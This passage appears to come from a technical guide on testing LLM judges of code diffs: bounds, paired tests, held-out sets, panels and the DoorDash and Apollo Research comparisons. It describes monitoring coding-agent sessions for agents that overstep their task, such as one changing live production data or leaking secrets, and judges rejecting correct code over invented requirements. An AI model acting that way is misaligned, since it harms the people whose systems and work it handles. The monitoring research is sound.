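The last line is for a judge that raises no false alarms on 20 clean diffs. A judge with a true rate of 14% would still raise none on 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The bound is one-sided because the team only worries that the rate is too high. So 20 clean diffs can't show that the false alarm rate is below 10%, even if the judge raises no false alarms. Showing that takes 29 clean diffs with no false alarms, and showing a rate below 5% takes 59.

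Pass bars for subgroups have the same problem. If only eight of the 40 bugs are critical, finding all eight shows only that the judge's true detection rate for critical bugs is above about 69%.

### Passing a bar and proving it

A team can apply an 80% bar by requiring a score of at least 80%, as in the invented example, or by requiring the whole one-sided interval to lie above 80%.

The first rule passes some bad judges and fails some good ones. With 40 fixtures, a judge whose true rate is 75% passes about 30% of the time, and a judge whose true rate is 85% fails about 14% of the time. The second rule rarely passes a bad judge, but it requires finding 37 of the 40 bugs, which even a judge with a true rate of 90% does only 42% of the time.

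The table shows roughly how many buggy fixtures the second rule needs for a judge that really is better than the bar to have an 80% chance of proving it.

| True rate exceeds the bar by | Bar of 70% | Bar of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 500 | 370 |
| 10 points | 120 | 80 |
| 20 points | 28 | 14 |

The last cell is for a perfect judge, which has to find all 14. If the false alarm limit is 10%, a judge with an actual false alarm rate of 5% needs about 180 clean fixtures.

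Few teams will build 370 fixtures by hand. A team with 40 can still reject poor candidates, but it should call the result a screening test and not claim that the judge "finds at least 80% of bugs". It could also lower the bar to a level it can prove with 40 fixtures.

### Comparing candidates on the same fixtures

If two judges review different diffs, one may get the easier ones. Giving both the same diffs removes that source of luck and lets the team look only at the cases where the judges disagree.

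Suppose a current judge finds 42 of 60 bugs (70%) and a challenger finds 50 (83%).

| | Challenger finds it | Challenger misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Current judge finds it** | 40 | 2 |
| **Current judge misses it** | 10 | 8 |

The 40 bugs that both judges found and the 8 that both missed don't help to choose between them. Only one judge found each of the other 12, and the challenger found 10 of those. If the judges were equally good, each of the 12 would be equally likely to have been found by either one, and the probability of a split of 10 to 2 or wider, in either direction, would be 158/4096, or 3.9%. This is the exact form of *McNemar's test*. If the team instead compared 70% with 83% as if they came from separate sets of bugs, the probability would be about 8%, so the same reviews would provide weaker evidence.

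This test needs more than the totals. The challenger could also have reached 50 by finding 18 bugs that the current judge missed and missing 10 that the current judge found. A split at least that uneven happens by luck 18% of the time, so the evidence for the challenger would be weak.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" reduction in noise. In one of his examples, two models' scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing removes a third of the variance in the difference between them. Detecting a small gap still takes many cases. In another example, 198 questions with one answer each give an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point gap, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

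Comparing many candidates also makes it more likely that some will differ by chance. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, about two of those pairs would look different even if all ten judges were equally good. Holm's correction tests the smallest probability against 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next against 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. The challenger's 3.9% would fail with only three comparisons, because the first threshold would be 1.7%. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies the correction to every pair, so that a user can't report only the favorable ones.

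### Why reruns and extra bugs add less than they seem to

Suppose a judge reviews the 40 buggy fixtures five times and finds the same 34 bugs each time. The interval is still 70% to 94%, because the team has tested only 40 bugs. Counting the reruns as 170 successes in 200 would wrongly narrow it to about 79% to 90%. The reruns show that the judge is stable, but not how it would handle a new bug.

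If the verdicts vary, averaging over reruns removes some noise. Miller works through a case where a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two runs per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that stronger models give more consistent output, so reruns will probably help less as models improve, but adding distinct cases always helps.

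Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, isn't a good substitute. At a lower temperature, the judge may always find a bug that it used to find 60% of the time, and never find one that it used to find 40% of the time. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, since the test then measures a different configuration.

Several bugs in one diff also provide less information than the same number in separate diffs, because a judge that misunderstands the diff or stops checking halfway through may miss them all. If there are 40 bugs, four in each of ten diffs, and results within a diff have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 16 independent bugs (40 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)). Qodo's 580 issues in 100 pull requests are grouped even more heavily. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that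 accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions to handle a similar problem, where one question has several paraphrases. A team can likewise draw whole diffs at random with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times to see how much the score varies. But this isn't reliable with only ten diffs either. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's adjustment for grouped questions also gave poor intervals on small sets. Recording one bug per diff is simpler.

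### Three ways luck misleads a team

**The best of many candidates looks better than it is.** Suppose ten judges each have a true detection rate of 80% and miss bugs independently. On 40 fixtures, the best of them will score about 89% on average. If all ten had a true rate of 75%, there would be a 97% chance that at least one reached an 80% bar. Real judges miss many of the same bugs, which usually reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

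Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders among 173 models scored 79.2%, and correcting for the bias lowers that to 78.3%. This 0.9-point drop is larger than the 0.8 points by which the typical new leader in 2025 had raised the top score. Keeping the test private doesn't remove the bias, which comes from sampling noise and not from leaked answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a company can gain an advantage by submitting several variants and publishing the best, even when the variants are identical.

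The remedy is a *held-out set*, a group of fixtures that nobody uses until the team has chosen a winner. The team then reports the winner's score on that set and compares that score with the bars. Xu and colleagues similarly picked leaders on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The uncorrected winning scores were off by 2.38 percentage points on average. Apollo Research, by contrast, chose and scored its panels on the same data.

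**Test diffs used to tune the prompt can't also give an unbiased score.** If an engineer tries ten prompts and keeps the best, the winning score is too high, just as it is when choosing the best of several models. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains this problem.

Repeated edits can make a judge worse while its score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out the case of an edit whose true harm is as large as the noise in the test. If both are 5 points, the edit looks like an improvement about 16% of the time, and its apparent gain then averages 2.6 points. An engineer who keeps every edit that raises the score will therefore keep some harmful ones.

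Here, too, the team needs fixtures that it didn't use for tuning. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), a study of whether models stay faithful to the data they are given, used 540 labelled cases to tune a judge's prompt and held out 108. It tested five judge configurations on both sets. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels on both but cost too much to run at full scale, so the study used Kimi K3 instead.

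A buggy diff and its clean twin should go in the same set, whether tuning or held-out, and so should several bugs from one change. Otherwise, the engineer may tune the prompt on near-copies of the held-out diffs. The held-out set can also be used for only one decision. If the winner fails and the engineer reads its mistakes to improve the prompt, those diffs become part of the tuning set, and the next candidate needs new held-out diffs.

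**A good judge can fail one of several bars by bad luck.** If a judge has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent bars, its chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To pass all five 90% of the time, it needs about a 98% chance on each. Real bars aren't fully independent, so the exact figures will differ, but each added bar gives a good judge another chance to fail. In the customer-service study, three of five judges failed because of their kappa on only one of two 30-item sets.

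The team should therefore keep only bars that would change its decision, and give the most fixtures to the bar that good candidates are most likely to fail. It can also allow one retest, on new fixtures, of any bar that a candidate fails. This raises the good judge's chance of passing each bar from 90% to 99%, and of passing all five from 59% to 95%. But it also helps bad judges, raising a 30% chance of passing a bar to 51%. So the team has to fix the number of retests beforehand, rather than keep retesting until a favourite passes.

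### From flags to a fault rate

A team that knows its judge's error rates can use the judge to estimate how often the author model writes buggy code. The share of diffs that the judge flags needs the same kind of correction as a lenient scorer's results. With *d* and *f* again standing for the detection rate and the false alarm rate,

true fault rate = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Suppose B flags 200 of 1,000 new diffs, or 20%. With *d* = 85% and *f* = 7.5%, the estimated fault rate is (0.20 − 0.075) / (0.85 − 0.075), or about 16%. If B had flagged only 5%, the estimate would be negative, and the team could only say that the fault rate is probably low.

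The formula comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds an interval that allows for uncertainty in *d* and *f* as well as in the flagged share. For B, the interval runs from about 2% to 24%. Judging more diffs would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 clean fixtures. With 400 clean fixtures and the same false alarm rate, it would shrink to about 12% to 22%. If the team can label only a fixed number of cases, the paper's rule for dividing them suggests about three clean fixtures for every buggy one here.

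An engineer could instead label 80 of the new diffs, chosen at random. If 13 were buggy, also about 16%, the interval would be roughly 9% to 26%, narrower than the one from B and its 80 fixtures. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge beats human labels alone. If the true fault rate is 10% and the judge is equally accurate on buggy and clean diffs, it has to be right about 93% of the time on both, even with unlimited diffs to review. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, reached the accuracy needed, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

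The correction is especially useful to a team with injected bugs because it still works if half the fixtures are buggy and only a few of the new diffs are, as long as *d* and *f* stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that several rival corrections become biased in that situation.

But *d* and *f* may change with the author model. Suppose one author model writes buggy diffs 20% of the time, and B finds 85% of them. Another writes buggy diffs 24% of the time, but its bugs are subtler and B finds 60%. B flags about 23% of the first model's diffs and 20% of the second's. If the team uses *d* = 85% for both, it will estimate that 20% of the first model's diffs and 16% of the second's are buggy, and prefer the worse author. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind on biology questions, where the corrected comparison favoured the weaker model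 with high confidence. One judge there had a gap between *d* and *f* of 9 points on one model's answers and 38 on the other's.

Fiedler also warns that the correction becomes unstable when *d* is barely above *f*, because it then divides by a number close to zero. A team should check both rates on labelled diffs from each author model before comparing the models. Even then, the interval describes only the judge configuration the team used. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard errors in two applications were 53–70% too small when they ignored choices such as the judge model and the prompt wording. Collecting more data didn't solve this, because the intervals narrowed around an answer that still depended on those choices.

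### Choosing which cases people label

Most of these remedies need more labels from people. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, try to get more out of each one by choosing the cases carefully. Their method has four steps:

1. The judge and several other models score every case.
2. A program measures how well the judge agrees with the other models over the whole collection.
3. It draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which that agreement is closest to the figure for the whole collection.
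4. People label only that subset, and the team uses it to estimate how well the judge agrees with people.

The method assumes that a subset typical of how the judge agrees with other models is probably also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Compared with random subsets, it reduced the average error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, saving about $1,042 at an expert rate of $500 an hour.

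A team that uses the method once is unlikely to gain much, because it beat random choice in only 53.8% of single trials. Its advantage was also smaller with 50 labels than with five. Unell and colleagues tested it on ratings of text, such as summaries and stories, and mainly with measures of correlation. It might suit a judge that rates the severity of an agent's missteps, but they didn't test it on code review or detection rates, and it isn't designed to pick the best of several judges. A random sample is safer for those purposes, and the intervals described above apply to it directly.

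## Choosing when no candidate is best on every measure

Several judges may clear every pass bar, and the one that finds the most bugs is often neither the cheapest nor the fastest. A team can start by discarding every judge that another candidate *dominates*, meaning that the other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This step doesn't require deciding how many dollars a point of precision is worth, because the discarded judge is no better on any measure.

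Apart from exact ties, each remaining judge beats every other on at least one measure, so the choice depends on the job and the budget. The team can set limits on price, delay and the number of wrong comments to suit the job, then choose the judge within those limits that finds the most bugs of the kind the team cares about.

### Ten code reviewers at DoorDash

In DashBench (2026), the food delivery company DoorDash ran ten configurations of a code reviewer on 105 of its own past pull requests. The set includes benign changes, which should draw almost no findings, and changes that the company later reverted or had to fix in a hurry.

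The engineers who wrote the changes labelled the candidate findings. DoorDash compared their labels with the original findings and with a model judge's verdicts, then settled disagreements by hand. These engineers had often missed valid issues or accepted weak claims, so DoorDash doesn't treat an accepted comment as proof of a real fault.

Eight of the ten configurations have two stages. A *scout* model reads the change and marks suspicious places, then a *reviewer* model investigates them and drops claims that don't hold up. The other two have only a reviewer. DoorDash weights precision and the detection rate by severity, counting a critical finding as 4, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. Cost and delay are per pull request.

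| Scout + reviewer | Precision | Detection rate | Cost | Delay | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 + Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 65.2% | $3.81 | 589 s | |
| Sonnet 4.6 + Opus 4.8 (in production) | 87.0% | 53.6% | $3.91 | 725 s or 25 s | Kimi + Fable, if 725 s |
| Kimi K2.6 + Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 45.8% | $2.35 | 264 s | |
| Sonnet 5 + Sonnet 5 | 77.3% | 40.1% | $6.55 | 658 s | Kimi + Opus |
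| Sonnet 5 + Opus 4.8 | 80.8% | 32.9% | $5.06 | 565 s | Kimi + Opus |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 84.1% | 30.7% | $0.75 | 170 s | |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 89.8% | 20.2% | $0.65 | 113 s | |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) + GPT-5.5 (high) | 91.5% | 19.9% | $5.95 | 620 s | |
| Composer 2.5 + GPT-5.5 (high) | 91.1% | 19.6% | $4.68 | 539 s | |
| Composer 2.5 + GPT-5.5 (medium) | 92.2% | 18.0% | $3.53 | 429 s | |

Both configurations with Sonnet 5 as the scout can clearly be ruled out. Whether the production reviewer can be ruled out depends on its delay, which DoorDash gives as 725.0 seconds in one table and 25.0 in another. The longer figure is probably right, because DoorDash calls a 264-second configuration the fastest two-stage one. If so, Kimi with Fable 5 dominates the production reviewer.

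Some of the other seven remain in the running only because of a small advantage. GPT-5.5 as both scout and reviewer has 1.7 points more precision than Opus 4.8 alone, but it costs nine times as much and finds slightly less. If every finding counts equally, its precision is lower, because 83% of its findings are real, compared with 86% for Opus 4.8.

The weighting also hides how many findings are false. Kimi with Opus 4.8 has a weighted precision of 82.3%, but only 396 of its 574 findings (69%) were real. Its false findings were mostly about minor issues, but developers still have to read them. Without the weighting, the production reviewer is slightly more precise than Kimi with Fable 5 (82.5% against 80.3%), so it is no longer dominated. A team therefore has to choose its measures before it starts discarding candidates, and each measure it adds makes it less likely that one candidate will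 dominate another.

DoorDash's conclusion that a scout improves coverage holds for Opus 4.8, whose detection rate rose from 20% to 33–54% with one. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, adding a scout lowered the rate from 31% to 20% or less, even though the number of real findings rose from 164 to 276 when GPT-5.5 was also the scout. The scout seems to have shifted GPT-5.5's reviews towards minor or repeated findings and away from serious bugs.

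### How severity changes the order

DoorDash also gives detection rates by severity for four of the configurations. The table converts these rates into the number of bugs found, with the rounded rate in brackets.

| Severity (number of bugs) | Kimi + Fable 5 | Sonnet 4.6 + Opus 4.8 | Kimi + Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (40) | 32 (80%) | 25 (63%) | 29 (73%) | 15 (38%) |
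| High (136) | 106 (78%) | 68 (50%) | 63 (46%) | 76 (56%) |
| Medium (271) | 154 (57%) | 145 (54%) | 117 (43%) | 55 (20%) |
| Low (385) | 180 (47%) | 198 (51%) | 103 (27%) | 16 (4%) |

Kimi with Fable 5 leads except on low-severity bugs, but the others rank differently in each of the top three rows. GPT-5.5 on its own has a poor overall rate mostly because it reports few medium and low bugs. It found 91 of the 176 critical and high bugs, almost as many as the production reviewer's 93, at a fifth of the price. But it found only 15 critical bugs, compared with the production reviewer's 25.

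A team that can spend a dollar per diff has to choose between the two reviewers without scouts. GPT-5.5 found more bugs, while Opus 4.8 made about half as many false claims (19 versus 36). A team that can spend four dollars and wait ten minutes would probably choose Kimi with Fable 5, which found 138 of the 176 serious bugs. That is 47 more than GPT-5.5 found alone, and each extra bug costs about $7.

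If the judge blocks merges, the severity it gives each finding matters too. All the findings that Kimi with Fable 5 rated critical were real, as were 96% of those it rated high, but only 65% of those it rated low. So the team could let only critical and high findings block a merge. DoorDash gives no precision for GPT-5.5's critical findings, probably because GPT-5.5 rated none critical. If so, it would never block a merge under a rule that blocks only on critical findings.

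Sometimes one kind of error is so much worse than the other that no candidate is suitable. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested several ways of turning a code reviewer's output into a decision. When accepting a bad patch was treated as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, all of them rejected every patch, so none of them is useful as a gate under that weighting.

DashBench's detection rates are probably too high. DoorDash measured them against the 832 distinct faults in its pool of confirmed findings, so a bug that nobody found doesn't lower any score. DoorDash gives no confidence intervals, and some of the gaps are small. Kimi with Opus 4.8 found 29 critical bugs and the production reviewer found 25. Even if the 29 include all 25, McNemar's test gives a 12.5% probability of a gap at least that wide arising by chance. DoorDash also doesn't report a separate false alarm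 rate for the benign changes, which a team choosing a blocking judge would want.

### Sixteen judges of agents' logs

Judges that score severity need to be evaluated with other measures. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models as judges on 2,904 coding-agent sessions. A model inserted failures into real sessions, such as exposed passwords, leaked personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions and security holes. Each judge read a whole session and scored the failure's severity from 1 to 10.

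Apollo reports two measures because the scores have two uses. *Spearman's rank correlation* is 1 if a judge puts the sessions in the same order as the reference scores, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. *Mean absolute error* is the average gap between the judge's scores and the reference scores, in points. A judge that scores every session two points too low has a rank correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 2. That judge would work for picking out the 50 worst sessions, but if an alert goes off at 8, it would miss every session with a reference score of 8 or 9.

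Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, 0.90, at $0.42 per session. Sonnet 5 without extra reasoning reached 0.89 for $0.19, with an average error of 0.96 points. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error, 0.90 points. Apollo's cheap choice is Gemini 3 Flash, at $0.04 per session. Apollo advises against using nine of the 16 models as single judges because, for each of them, another model is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

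The models also differ in how severely they judge. Apollo gives two examples. In one, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In the other, an agent committed a website token that is public by design.

| | Reference | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested production run | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
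| Public token committed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Claude models often identify a violation correctly but then discount it, especially if the work looks local or internal. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discount the least. Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to score violations as production incidents whatever the context, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to excuse behaviour that nobody had explicitly forbidden. A threshold that works for one judge may therefore be wrong for its replacement, even if both rank sessions equally well.

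Extra reasoning raised the rank correlation of small models by 0.06 to 0.09 but hardly changed it for the strongest models. For GPT-5.5, it reduced the average error by 0.05 points and cost an extra $0.10 per session. Apollo suspects that the required written rationale already provides most of the benefit. Longer rationales weren't associated with better scores.

The main weakness of the comparison is that several models, which had information about the injected failure, produced and corrected the reference scores. Apollo adjusted this process until its own reviewers agreed with the result in 99 of 100 sessions, but a judge still does well by agreeing with other models, whether or not they are right. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agree with each other more closely (0.93) than any judge agrees with the reference.

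### Why different models help more than reruns

A team can also use a *panel* of several judges and combine their scores or verdicts. Averaging helps when the judges' errors partly cancel. If one judge tends to score sessions two points too low, rerunning it doesn't remove that bias, but adding a judge that scores one point too high leaves the average only half a point too low.

Errors also vary from session to session, and here the gain depends on how similar the judges are. Suppose that each of *k* judges is typically off by one point and that *r* is the correlation between their errors. Their average is then typically off by

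√((1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*) / *k*).

If two judges each have an error of 1 point and their errors are independent, averaging their scores reduces the error to 0.71 points. Apollo found correlations of up to 0.78 within the Claude family. At 0.78, the averaged error would be 0.94 points, so the second judge would remove only 6% of the error.

Apollo's results fit this calculation. Averaging different models consistently beat rerunning one model, and the best panels of every size combined different model families. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 together reached a rank correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92, for $0.89 per session. These small gains are upper limits because Apollo held out no sessions for the final comparison. The circular labels may also favour panels, since an average of several models may resemble a reference made by several models.

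A judge that isn't worth using alone can still improve a panel. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the nine dominated models, but it belongs to the trio with the lowest error, 0.82. GPT-5.4 Nano is also dominated, but Apollo recommends pairing it with Gemini 3 Flash, which costs $0.044 per session for the pair. So a team considering a panel shouldn't discard dominated judges before trying them in combination.

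Most of the benefit of adding judges comes early. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), where models rated the sentiment and toxicity of text, adding a second judge reduced bias more than any later addition.

Reruns are more useful when judges write findings, because another run can report a bug that the first one missed. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a code-review benchmark, found that merging several reviews raised F1 markedly, whether they came from one model or several. *When Does a Second Model Help?* compared pairs of reviews of material with planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than combining different ones.

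### Majority, any objection or average

When judges give yes-or-no verdicts, the team needs a rule for combining them. The table shows the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate for three judges, each of which alone catches 80% of bugs and objects to 10% of clean diffs. The right-hand column assumes a correlation of 0.4 between their errors and uses a statistical model in which some cases are harder for every judge, taken from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026).

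| Rule | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 80%, 10% | 80%, 10% |
| Majority objects | 90%, 3% | 82%, 8% |
| Any judge objects | 99%, 27% | 93%, 19% |

A majority vote catches more bugs and raises fewer false alarms, but only slightly when the judges' errors are correlated. Adding more judges then helps little. A majority of nine would catch 84% of bugs with correlated errors, compared with 98% with independent ones. Flagging a change when any judge objects catches more bugs but raises more false alarms in both cases.

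Correlations this high are realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By Kohli's calculation, which works like the earlier one for several bugs in one diff, the nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right on only 90.9% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open-weight judges were worth only 3.5 independent ones.

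A panel can be worse than its best member. The best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two of Kohli's three main datasets and practically tied with it on the other. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 short programs. The majority vote was correct on 82.4% of them and the best judge on 87.2%, while accepting every program would have scored 80.4%. Two judges rejected 43% and 53% of the programs, though fewer than 20% of the programs were wrong, and their votes counted as much as the best judge's. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, the best code-review panel only tied with the strongest single reviewer.

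This doesn't contradict Apollo's results, because its best panels combined models of similar quality. A team should always compare a panel against its best member on held-out fixtures, not against the average member, which is much easier to beat.

The "any judge objects" rule can produce too many false alarms in large panels. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested twelve models on detecting faulty citations. When one objection was enough to flag a citation, the panel caught 99.5% of the faulty ones but also flagged 88.1% of the good ones. Requiring at least seven objections reduced these rates to 77.9% and 19.1%.

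Applying the same rule to repeated readings gives a similar trade-off. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied faulty Python functions that had already passed their visible tests. One reading by the main judge caught 10.7% of them. Eight readings together caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of correct functions. Twenty readings by three model families caught 48.2% and flagged 36.0% of correct functions. If one function in ten were faulty, only about 13% of the functions flagged by those twenty readings would be faulty. Four readings by another model, with more reasoning, caught 32.7% and flagged 10.7% of correct functions, so a better judge may help more than extra readings.

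A panel's performance depends on which models are in it as well as how many. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) formed every possible panel from six open models and accepted a database query only if all members approved it. Larger panels accepted fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones, and panels of the same size performed very differently.

A team can also set the number of objections needed to reject an item somewhere between one and a majority. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' programs. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the bad feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the good feedback. They chose four using labelled data, so a team has to find its own number on its tuning fixtures. More than a quarter of the bad feedback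 got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught it.

With severity scores, averaging is a third option. Suppose a panel of Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 judges Apollo's two examples, and a score of 7 triggers an alert. The production run averages 6 and the public token 3.7, so neither averaging nor a majority rule flags either one. "Any judge objects" flags both because GPT-5.5 gave each a 7. At a threshold of 6, averaging and the majority rule both flag the production run but not the token. The threshold therefore matters as much as the rule, and the team has to set it for the panel it will use.

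The team doesn't need every judge to vote on every case. When three judges decide by majority, the third can change the verdict only if the first two disagree. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), where three models checked answers about office documents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 88.9% of the checks. Asking Gemini 3.1 Pro only about the rest would have given the same majority verdicts with about 30% fewer calls. Shu ran a fifth of each program's tests only when the panel split 4–3 and let the result overrule the majority, which raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. But using those tests alone on every program was right 87.6% of the time. The tests had an advantage, though, because the full test suite also defined the correct answers.

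### Would another judge change the conclusion?

The three models in the office benchmark marked 63.5%, 53.6% and 41.7% of the same checks as passed, so a pass rate can depend heavily on the judge. A team that relies on one judge can check whether the choice of judge affects its decision by repeating the scoring with another.

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compared two judges in a study of compressed language models that answered financial questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the main judge. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 3,000 of the same answers without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts, and the two agreed on 91.6%. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 answers on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed, also without seeing the verdicts. The researcher sided with DeepSeek in about three out of five disagreements. DeepSeek tended to reject acceptable answers,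 while Claude tended to accept wrong ones.

Ye and colleagues then rescored every model with Claude. Scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference between the texts used to guide the compression stayed significant and kept its direction. The main comparison therefore didn't depend on which of the two judges they used. The team still has to rescore with a second judge in each new study, because a shift that varies by up to 11 points could reverse a small difference.

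Suppose one judge flags 12% of one coding agent's diffs and 18% of another's, and a second judge flags 20% and 27%. Both judges rank the first agent higher. But if the team had decided to use an agent only if fewer than 15% of its diffs were flagged, the first agent would pass under the first judge and fail under the second. If changing the judge changes the decision or reverses the ranking, an engineer should label the diffs on which the judges disagree, since only those can explain the difference. The engineer should also label a sample of the diffs on which they agree, because comparing the judges can't reveal a mistake they both make.

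## Adversarial judging

*Adversarial judging* can mean two things. A team may use a *fault-finding prompt*, which tells the judge to attack the diff or to presume that it is broken. Or it may set up a *debate*, in which models argue about the work before a judge decides. In a debate, the judge has the models' arguments to read, and its own instructions can stay neutral.

Both differ from fixtures that people write to be hard, such as the bugs that CriticGPT's contractors tested against a critic model. These fixtures make the test harder but don't change the judge.

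Some systems combine the two practices. *Adversarial Review* (2026) includes its prompts for a reviewer and a critic of pull requests. The reviewer looks for bugs and must cite a line or snippet for each, but may say that the diff looks correct. The critic then attacks both the review and the diff, checking whether every reported issue is a real bug and whether the reviewer missed any.

The argument for a fault-finding prompt is that judges tend to approve what they are shown, and that one fault is enough to refute a change, while confirming it requires ruling out every fault. A judge that looks for a fault should therefore catch more bugs than one that gives a balanced opinion.

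### Do judges approve too easily?

The main evidence that model judges accept too much bad work comes from the National University of Singapore. Jain and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge all of the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, marking it invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5%), but it also accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%).

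Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with error rates like these is right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepts all feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the research group's summary of the study, also notes that models with high leaderboard rankings were not reliably good judges.

Jin and Chen found the opposite error. For each of more than 700 small Python tasks from three benchmarks, they paired a correct program with a buggy one. Five models had to say, without running the programs, whether each one met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both, plus a corrected program if the verdict was no.

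Each cell below gives the share of correct programs that the model rejected, then the share of buggy programs that it accepted.

| Benchmark and model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 26.2%, 2.4% | 58.5%, 0% | 73.2%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6%, 8.5% | 23.2%, 7.3% | 34.1%, 5.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2%, 2.4% | 34.1%, 1.2% | 36.0%, 0.6% |
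| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3%, 17.1% | 86.6%, 6.7% | 84.1%, 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9%, 6.7% | 31.1%, 14.6% | 48.8%, 4.9% |
| **MBPP** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 35.9%, 3.7% | 74.1%, 0% | 87.9%, near 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7%, 10.3% | 35.1%, 11.1% | 39.6%, 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.5%, 6.6% | 55.7%, 6.9% | 62.3%, 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7%, 3.6% | 91.9%, 0.4% | 88.2%, 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9%, 5.3% | 47.8%, 7.1% | 74.3%, 4.3% |

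Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for an explanation and a fix made every model reject more correct code and accept less buggy code than asking for a verdict alone. Asking for an explanation without a fix had no consistent effect, and it made Mistral more lenient. Models accepted a far larger share of bugs on the third benchmark, QuixBugs, up to 40% for Mistral, though it has just 40 pairs.

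Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongly rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of them, the judge claimed a general logic error, often without an example that anyone could check. The judge invented a requirement in another 14.1%, claimed a nonexistent boundary error in 13.2%, and misread the requirement in 11.7%. False boundary errors could also affect the discount example, where a judge may object to `>` in the buggy diff because boundary mistakes are common, then object to `>=` in the clean twin for the same reason.

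### How both results can hold

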